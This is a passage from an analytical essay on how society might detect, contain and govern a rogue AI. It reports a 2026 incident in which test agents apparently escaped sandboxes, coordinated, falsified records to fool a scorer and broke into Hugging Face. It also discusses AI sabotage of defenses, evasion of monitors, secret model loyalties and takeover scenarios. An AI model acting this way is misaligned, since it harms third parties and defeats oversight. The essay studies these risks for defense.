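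Kokotajlo also fears that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because it would think of an attack they hadn't foreseen or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that a takeover and the defenses against it both depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag seems tolerable.

How much a lead matters depends on whether progress speeds up. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening. By the calculation used for pivotal acts, a six-month lead would grow from a 2.4-fold advantage to a nearly 8,000-fold one if automated research made progress ten times as fast. Davidson's reply is strongest for attacks that need robot armies or new factories, and much weaker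 for hacking and persuasion, which need no construction. Slow construction can also hurt the defenders, because a virus spreads in weeks and fitting filters in every school takes years.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a more basic objection. In the scenario, the best AIs are all allied with each other, and they would also design the filters, vaccines and secure software. If a defense threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Byrnes raised the opposite problem when he doubted that people would trust even a good AI with their defenses.

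Davidson suggested a test for sabotage. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts separately write their own list. If the humans had a great idea that the AI left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted this would work in practice. He said OpenAI could do far more to prevent a concentration of power, but few people take its inaction as proof of bad intent because there is no consensus about what it should be doing. An AI could avoid suspicion in the same way by working visibly on every defense except the ones that would stop it. He conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses.

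The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that having several superintelligent AIs would not necessarily help, because they could cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could inform on the others in exchange for a reward, and that people can use courts and contracts to make their promises to AIs credible. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough.

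Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, objected to the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. Some people had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not paid for large defenses in advance or ended the risky virus research he had brought up with Critch. His objection is about whether institutions will prepare in time, so better technology alone doesn't answer it.

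### Four conditions

For many independent defenders to hold off a rogue AI, four things have to be true:

1. **Some capable AI is trustworthy.** At least one system close to the frontier has to work honestly for the people who use it.
2. **The lag is short.** That system can't be far behind the most dangerous one.
3. **Deployment is wide.** The defenses have to reach most of the places an attacker could use, including poor and badly run ones.
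4. **Failures are independent.** A flaw in one model, program or company must not appear in all the others at once.

The conditions can conflict. Kokotajlo expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. If so, trustworthy systems would tend to arrive later than others.

Having many developers offers more protection when their chances of success are independent. Suppose five companies each have a 30 percent chance of producing a trustworthy AI. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. If they all use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance is still 30 percent. Demski thinks even thousands of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

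### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Computer security in 2026 is a partial test of this strategy. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. On October 21 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without a password.

According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security company Calif found one of the flaws in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Calif then worked with the PHP Foundation, the small nonprofit that maintains the language, to get fixes to the largest web hosts before announcing anything.

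The embargo on the PHP vulnerabilities did not fully hold. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attacks to October 17, four days before the fix. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that details leaked ahead of the planned disclosure. European and British cyber agencies advised organizations to disconnect systems, and many websites went offline before the fix was ready. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, still judges that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins.

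Accounts of the damage differ. About a week after the fix, the security specialist Adrian Sanabria had seen successful attacks only on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract hackers. The public exploits didn't seem to work, because the flaws are hard to use. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account, but Tom's Hardware reported in a November headline that the exploit was ravaging servers. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

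The case meets the condition about trustworthy AI, at least at present levels of ability. The models did what the researchers asked, and people could check the results. The case doesn't address Demski's worry about much more capable systems that pretend to help. Calif also said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

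The defenders' lead over attackers was uncomfortably short. Two teams found the same flaws within weeks of each other, so a third could have too. About two months passed between Calif's discovery and the first known attacks, and preparing the release took all of that time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers are also using AI to exploit weaknesses sooner after finding them.

Deploying the fix was the weakest part. Large hosts had it early, but many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Sanabria notes that PHP is also inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, though he considers these a low risk unless they are exposed to the internet. Whittaker blames the slow repair partly on how decentralized the software is. No central operator could push the update to everyone, so each owner had to act, and some don't know that they use PHP.

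The failures were never independent, because most of the web shared the same two flaws. Millions of separately owned servers can fail together if they run the same systems, so a distributed defense needs a variety of systems as well as many owners.

The handling of a PHP vulnerability also supports Yudkowsky's objection. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem since 2024. According to Whittaker, they left the bugs alone because nobody could exploit them at the time. The fix came only after someone had built a working attack, though still before any attack on the scale that people feared, which is a better outcome than Yudkowsky's argument would predict.

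A lack of money causes part of the delay. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that it has one full-time staff member, and Whittaker reports that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidize its security tools for defenders who lack resources. That helps, but maintainers who already have more bug reports than they can handle need people to check the reports and fix the bugs. OpenAI's Patch the Planet program partly meets this need by having security engineers review each finding before it reaches the maintainers and then help write the fix.

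### Who counts as a defender?

Defenders would have more time if they got the strongest models before everyone else. Anthropic does something close to this. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a specialized security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and its *Daybreak* (2026) describes using OpenAI's models to find and repair critical flaws in browsers and operating systems.

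In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argues that the July break-in at Hugging Face previewed what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do, so organizations should improve their security now. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so vetted defenders with early access lose most of their advantage if they don't use it within half a year.

At present, the company that owns a model decides who can use it as a defender. A large bank with a security team is easy to approve. A volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies depend on may have no employer to vouch for them, and a hospital in a country that the company doesn't serve may not be able to apply at all. When the people left out ask for help responding to an attack, a model's ordinary safeguards can also block their requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) has the stated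 aim of "democratizing" AI-powered defense, but a company still decides whom to include.

Widening the group also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each approved organization has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking its access to a criminal. With 20 organizations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent a year, and with 200 it is about 63 percent. But a group small enough to make leaks unlikely would leave some people unprotected.

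Companies can partly avoid this problem by sharing results instead of access. If the holder of a strong model finds a flaw and sends the maintainers a tested repair, every user of the software benefits without having to qualify for access to the model. This lets the holder choose which software to examine first, so maintainers and public agencies should have a say in the order. Companies could also approve people according to what they maintain instead of whom they work for, publish the criteria, and let an outside body hear appeals.

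Early access isn't centralized control as long as each company decides only about its own models, because a defender turned down by one company can ask another or wait for an open-weight equivalent. It would become centralized if a government made every developer use a single list of approved defenders. Buterin's readers would probably object to that. When he polled people on three social platforms in 2023, large majorities said they would rather see a dangerous technology delayed by ten years than monopolized, whichever monopolist he named.

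Early access carries a further risk if the model itself might go rogue. The approved organizations include those with the most sensitive networks, and they would be running the newest model when people knew least about its behavior. A defender can reduce this risk by having the model study a copy of the software on an isolated machine, since finding a flaw in source code doesn't require access to the live system.

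## Detecting and stopping a rogue AI after it escapes

Air filters, software patches and early access to strong models will sometimes fail, leaving someone to deal with an AI that is already acting outside its developer's control. The response has five steps: detecting the AI, tracing it to whoever built or launched it, stopping its spread, removing every copy, and repairing the damage.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a similar sequence, based on the one security teams follow after an ordinary computer break-in. Containment means cutting the AI off from the data centers, networks and electricity it needs. Responders have to keep it cut off until they have removed every copy, because a dormant copy on a forgotten machine could start again when someone reconnects it.

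### Copying against removal

How hard these steps are depends mostly on time. If the number of copies doubles every d days and the response takes T days to begin, one escaped copy becomes

2^(T/d)

copies. With daily doubling, a response that starts after 4 days faces 16 copies, and one that starts after 10 days faces 1,024.

Starting to remove copies is not enough, because the AI keeps making new ones. If responders remove a share f of all copies each day, the outbreak shrinks only when

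f > 1 − 2^(−1/d)

If a rogue AI's copies double every day, defenders have to remove more than half of them each day to reduce their number. Removing about 10 percent a day is enough if the copies double once a week.

Responders also have limited staff. If a single copy doubles daily, there will be 100 copies after about six and a half days, so a team that can clean 100 machines a day has to start before then to get ahead of the growth. Doubling the size of the team gives it just one more day. The team also has to remove every copy. If it removes 99 percent of 1,024 copies, the ten that remain can grow back to 1,000 within a week.

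Copies of a rogue AI could not keep doubling for long, since each one needs a computer that can run it. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes a whole server with eight data center chips, so 1,024 copies would need about 8,200 chips, which would be hard to steal unnoticed. A smaller model could spread much further but would be less capable.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could break into vulnerable computers and start working copies there. Among the models that succeeded at least once, success rates ranged from 6 to 81 percent of attempts. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) examined whether very small models could write the code and data needed to train their own successors. Neither paper measured a doubling time on the real internet, so the formula illustrates the problem responders would face but does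 not predict how fast an outbreak would grow.

### Ten weeks in 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company without being told to. It began inside OpenAI, which was training and testing models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the models off the internet and apart from each other.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
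| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their access |
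| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents get back onto the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI it was |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that finds the cause |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

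The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to message each other and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They already had the answers, but they wrongly believed the program would also check how they got them. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn more about the scoring.

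Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and 13. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the intruder had been mapping what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things."

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own software, which uses AI to separate worrying security signals from routine ones. According to Tom's Hardware, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI did not stop the test until July 19 or 20, about 12 days after the agents had regained internet access. If the agents had been copying themselves outside OpenAI and the number of copies had doubled daily, there would have been four copies after two days and about 4,100 after 12.

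OpenAI reacted slowly despite early signs. The team that saw the messages in May and the staff who handled the June alert each knew part of what was happening, but the leaders who responded to the July 5 outage did not realize that agents were coordinating. Their cleanup removed the agents' access but did not address why the agents kept looking for ways out, and within three days the agents had found another. On July 19, a different OpenAI model in a separate test used material the earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator access again. Incomplete removal can therefore help an AI that was not involved in the original escape.

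Attribution required OpenAI and Hugging Face to cooperate, because each held part of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

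RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, acting as senior US national security officials, had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was one of their main needs too, because it would shape how other countries responded. A central office that collected incident reports and looked for matches could have connected the two companies sooner, even without the power to give anyone orders.

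Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

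Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. If a prevention regime had removed strong open-weight models, Hugging Face would have had to wait for a commercial provider to make an exception. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Axios that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). His company's business is hosting open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

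The Hugging Face case supports a narrow claim, that defenders need a capable model no outside company can switch off or restrict during an emergency. Publishing weights to everyone is one way to provide such a model, and licensing private copies to hospitals, banks and security firms could be another. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Other incidents came to light that summer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, the earliest in April. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer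 refused the code without having been assigned to watch for rogue AI. That is a point in favor of distributed defense, but the project was lucky to have someone so careful.

### Why July does not settle the matter

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records examined contained some falsified entries. In every case the investigators saw, the aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The agents discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning, which they did not seem interested in disguising.

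An AI trying to avoid people might have made fewer requests, avoided crashing a shared service and left no messages behind. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) thinks the agents could easily have done more of this if they had focused on human investigators. Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, expected in August that leading models would be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months. She warned that the attack might be the last warning this clear. One commenter doubted that most routes to an AI takeover would be available that soon, and another replied that the forecast covered only the first step.

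The agents reached into other companies' systems, but their models ran on OpenAI's chips, so stopping the test stopped the agents. OpenAI could readily stop them once it knew what they were doing, so they met the first condition for rogue AI more clearly than the second. Even so, OpenAI needed until July 23 to shut down all reported uses of that family of models, and it found one more version running on July 29. Finding every copy would be much harder if some were on rented servers in other countries.

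The case may overstate the usual danger in one respect, because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. It later found that its normal safeguards could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. But the target was unusually well prepared. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face is an AI company that already used AI for its defense, and that a similar attack on a weaker organization could have caused much more damage.

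### Watching AI agents inside the developer

The developer can best shorten the response time, because it can read what its agents write while they work. OpenAI already had monitors, AI systems that read other models' step-by-step reasoning and flag suspicious plans, but it did not run them on these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the July records and concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

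OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI eventually wants a system that stops the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person.

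A simple comparison shows why pausing on weak evidence makes sense. If a pause costs C, a missed escape costs H and the chance that the alarm is real is p, pausing is worthwhile when

p > C/H

If pausing a test costs $100,000 and an escape would cost $100 million, pausing is worthwhile when the alarm has at least a 0.1 percent chance of being real. A response that costs $50 billion would not be worthwhile for that escape even if the alarm were certainly real. Cheap measures can therefore be automatic, while expensive ones need strong evidence of a much larger danger.

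Monitoring AI agents inside a laboratory also intrudes very little on people, since it covers software and the staff who direct it. But the agents may interfere with the monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A monitor that relies on agents writing down their reasoning honestly would also miss an agent that had learned to leave out its plans.

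Keeping a second set of records outside the company, beyond the agents' reach, would make tampering harder. An outside body could hold those records without any power over what the company builds. It could also have noticed that the May, June and July alerts were related. Wijk and colleagues did a version of this after the attack, but they had only six days on site, examined only part of the incident and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

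### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps enough to protect many data centers, but it could still badly damage power grids. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

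Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but may not be possible. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Stop the routing of traffic.** The United States would need control over nearly all of the largest network companies, many of which are foreign.
- **Switch off the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine of them are American. But stored copies would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
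- **Disconnect the physical hubs and undersea cables.** There are more than 1,000 hubs and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest hubs and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though much of the rest would find another way through.

Any of these measures would also cut people off. Payments, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies depend on the internet, as would the people trying to coordinate the response. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it from each machine.

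The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could run the second kind on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built such a tool, and a program that could break into computers everywhere and defeat an opponent that adapts could itself escape control.

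Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore essential. This is good evidence against relying on a last-minute global response, but weaker evidence for a worldwide prevention regime. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating one network or cutting power to one data center, and assumed that countries had prepared nothing together. Vermeer thinks advance planning with other countries could allow faster local and regional responses.

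### Which powers need a central body

Most early responses belong to whoever owns the affected machines, and the need for central authority grows as the AI spreads.

| Response | Who can carry it out | Does it need a central body? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a test or switch off a model | The developer | No |
| Replace stolen passwords and rebuild machines | The victim | No |
| Close an account on rented servers | The cloud company | No, but someone has to warn it |
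| Isolate a network or stop a data center | Its owner | Only if the owner refuses or cannot be reached |
| Isolate a whole region or country | Many network companies | Yes, a national authority |
| Disconnect most of the internet | Companies and governments in many countries | Yes, and it may still fail |

A government's power to order a data center to stop is central but limited. The government can use it without watching everyone's computers or deciding in advance who may build AI. This power differs from centralized control as defined here, as long as the order applies only to a system that is already out of control and is lifted once the danger has passed.

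Gruetzemacher matches the stronger measures to the kind of incident. For accidents, such as trading programs that interact too quickly for people to follow, he recommends "circuit breakers" that act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an AI that resists, he recommends deliberate steps that governments authorize one at a time, up to shutting off electricity. He thinks governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while the harsher steps would need the kind of authorization used for national security.

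### Can the powers exist only for emergencies?

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise held in Washington that April. Participants played American agencies and the Chinese government as uncertain reports arrived of a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They had to judge which reports to believe, how strongly to react and what the law allowed. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual." After a second exercise in June, the institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

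Some governments have since started to practice for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes simulations in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members.

An emergency power also needs a rule for when the emergency begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels, starting at 0 for normal operation, that could serve as a basis for one. A law could allow stronger measures at each higher level. But the institute did not publish its Level 2 rating of the July break-in until August 6, more than three weeks after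 the attack ended. An emergency response that had to wait for experts to agree would probably start too late.

Stock markets use an automatic trigger to respond quickly to emergencies. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index falls 7 percent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and trading resumes automatically. This works because everyone can see the index. The nearest equivalents for AI would be events a developer can check quickly, such as a model contacting an outside server during a test that forbids it. However, a rogue AI might set off even a good trigger on purpose to disable the systems its opponents were using.

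Narrow powers are the easiest to confine to emergencies. A regulator's order to stop one data center could expire after 72 hours unless a court renewed it, and the owner could claim compensation for a false alarm. To issue such an order, the regulator would need a phone number for the data center, a legal basis and regular drills, but no permanent access to the facility.

Engineers would have to build a shutdown switch for the whole internet into networks everywhere and keep it working for years, and whoever controlled it could use it at any time. In January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet companies to disconnect the country during mass protests, and most of it stayed offline for about five days. A rule reserving the switch for rogue AI would depend on the government that controlled the switch obeying the rule.

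Gruetzemacher also wants countries to prepare for the side effects of containment by strengthening supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders who know that people can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time, which would help against a fast-moving AI. These preparations would also make an unnecessary shutdown easier to order. But a hospital that can run for a week without the internet is safer during an outage, whether the cause is a rogue AI, a false alarm or its own government.

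## Weighing the danger of concentrated power

A regulator that can stop one runaway data center for 72 hours could do limited harm if the wrong people ran it. Centralized control needs a far stronger body, which many people who favor distributed defense think would be more dangerous than the rogue AI it was meant to prevent. They have several separate reasons, so answering one may not answer the others.

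### Who would end up running it

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that control over AI would attract the people who most want power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for the most capable models. He argues that such a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He concludes that a regulator who demands a guarantee must keep the public away from the model and allow only a narrow service built on it, such as a chatbot. The developer's staff would still have the full model and could study, retrain and use it without those limits.

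If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the people with the full model will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Others will then try to steal the weights, take over the companies that hold them, or get onto the licensing board, which Howard calls "potentially the most powerful group in the world." This can happen even if nobody is corrupt at the start. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) similarly argues from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

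The argument about concentrated power is strongest against licensing, which lets a few companies build what others may not. A ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop the leading companies too, so there would be less power to seize. But its enforcers would still have inspectors, a register of the world's chips and legal cover for attacking other countries, and some people would want to control them.

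### Why it might never end

Bostrom himself warns that the capture of a world government could be "game over for political progress," because the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He also lists less dramatic harms. Surveillance would take away the anonymity that protects people with unpopular beliefs, and people who think everything they say is on record might become bland and cautious. A world government would also be further from the people it ruled than any national one, and so more likely to stagnate or drift away from the public interest.

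In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason to expect controls on AI to be permanent. The controls would have to keep growing, from new models to open-weight ones, then to access through company services and to what researchers may publish. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation regime every few years in this way. The next technology with both good and dangerous uses would then raise the same demands. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

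The historical examples are mixed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions. But after terrorists began using dynamite, the FBI expanded its surveillance, and the country accepted it. The encryption controls ended in a country with independent judges and a growing industry that opposed them, and a world authority over AI might face neither.

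The dispute about permanence is sharpest over Bostrom's suggestion to build surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused. He quotes a writer named Sanchez, who imagines a government that installs cameras in every home and switches them on only with a warrant. The system might respect the law for many years, but it would be hard to dismantle and would give too much power to people moved by panic, malice or misplaced confidence.

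Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He adds that even if the project made totalitarianism somewhat more likely, the protection might be worth the added risk. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defended him, saying Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism is an astronomical risk, so the dispute is over how to weigh that risk.

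Building the system carefully in calm times helps only if its safeguards survive a crisis. The years it takes to build such a system also protect people, because a frightened government couldn't get one quickly. If the system already existed, the government would only have to change the rules. Bostrom himself expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

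### Seizing power with AI

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how AI could remove this check. They are concerned with three routes:

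- **Loyalty to the leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve that person covertly. Because models help to build later models, the loyalty could pass to their successors and reach the governments and armies that use them.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has sole use of models that are better than people at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and runs as many copies as its chips allow.

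Central control could make some of these routes harder and others easier. Government inspectors inside the companies could make secret loyalties harder to plant. Exclusive access would become more likely, because the controller would deliberately limit how many groups have the strongest models. An authority that used AI to enforce its decisions would also have the obedient force that the first route requires. The unwritten agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions would preserve part of the old check.

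One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* thought that a person who tried to seize power with AI would probably also make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. The commenter added that if the AIs handed power back to the plotter, that would be at least some evidence that alignment was working.

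### One target, fewer rivals and a single barrier

Narayanan and Kapoor made their fullest case against central control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, from resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Governments, model developers, application developers, organizations that use AI and individual users can all exercise some control over it. Supporters of nonproliferation want that control as close to governments as possible, while supporters of resilience usually want it as close to individual users as possible.

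In their view, centralizing control can create the conditions for a rogue AI. Developers who don't trust users to act safely may let the model make the safety decisions, then give it more information to improve those decisions. For example, a chatbot that can read a user's search history might be better at recognizing malicious requests. Together, these steps give the AI more authority and more access.

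A central controller would probably go through the same steps on a larger scale, because it would be hard for human staff to review the activity of every large cluster in the world. A rogue AI that took over the controller's systems would have the chip records and shutdown keys in one place. If separate institutions held them, it would have to break into each one.

Central control would also remove rivals who might notice a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that some safety research needs. Many products would also depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. If each laboratory independently has a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw in time, one laboratory misses it 80 percent of the time, while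 ten all miss it about 11 percent of the time. But each laboratory could also lose control of a model, so extra laboratories help only if they find more problems than they cause.

The remaining objection is that a nonproliferation policy is brittle because it relies on one barrier. That barrier fails if somebody leaks the weights, if a cheaper training method appears, or if an adversary learns to train its own models. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cutting training costs could break it, and that the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defenses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defense. If they are right about availability, a central controller would create dangers and provide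 little protection.

Brittleness is a weaker objection to a regime that also invests in other defenses, which is possible in principle. In practice, restrictions can conflict with those defenses, because rules that keep strong models from attackers may also keep them from defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They call US chip export controls modest and think that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

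They also admit resilience is politically harder than it sounds. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has been bad at providing. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, which makes restriction tempting even where it protects less.

### What the critics have to answer

Some of the critics' premises have not held up well. Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it, because he thought a model could do no harm until someone used it. A rule about deployed products would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. Howard also cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast now looks too low, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, since he was mainly discussing what would happen if AI became extremely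 powerful.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, partly because organizations make a system prove itself in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. The agents in July took access that nobody had given them, so this safeguard did not apply. But the incident supports their view that the main defenses belong with the likely targets of an attack, since Hugging Face's own security software caught the intruders.

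Wide access also helps people who want to seize power. A government can download the same open-weight model as a dissident and use it to read its citizens' messages. Howard expects the many people with good intentions to outweigh the few with bad ones, but the outcome also depends on who has the most computing power. Most AI compute is in the United States, largely in data centers that a few companies own. Even if everyone had the same weights, those companies could run far more copies than anyone else, so publishing models would narrow but not close the gap in power that Howard fears.

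Markets may concentrate power without a regulator's help. Howard acknowledges this, noting that companies use their best models to build better ones, and that Google has its own chips, its own data centers and more data than anyone else. A world without central control could still end up with one dominant company, run by executives nobody elected. Antitrust law is one possible remedy, but enforcing it also requires a strong government.

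Narayanan and Kapoor openly acknowledge that reducing one danger can increase the other. They write that encouraging competition and open-weight models would make AI easier to govern if it develops like earlier technologies, but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls. They recommend encouraging both cautiously and being ready to change course. However, people may be unable to undo the publication of a model or the creation of a world authority, which limits their ability to change course.

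The simplest reply to all the critics is that extinction is worse than bad government, since people can overthrow a government only if they are alive. Yoshua Bengio also wants democratic checks on whoever controls AI. In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a multilateral network of nonprofit laboratories that would develop defenses against rogue AI. With several laboratories, the failure or capture of any one would be less dangerous. This answers the objection about a single target better than the one about permanence, because the countries running the network could still agree to shut others out.

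### A break-even comparison

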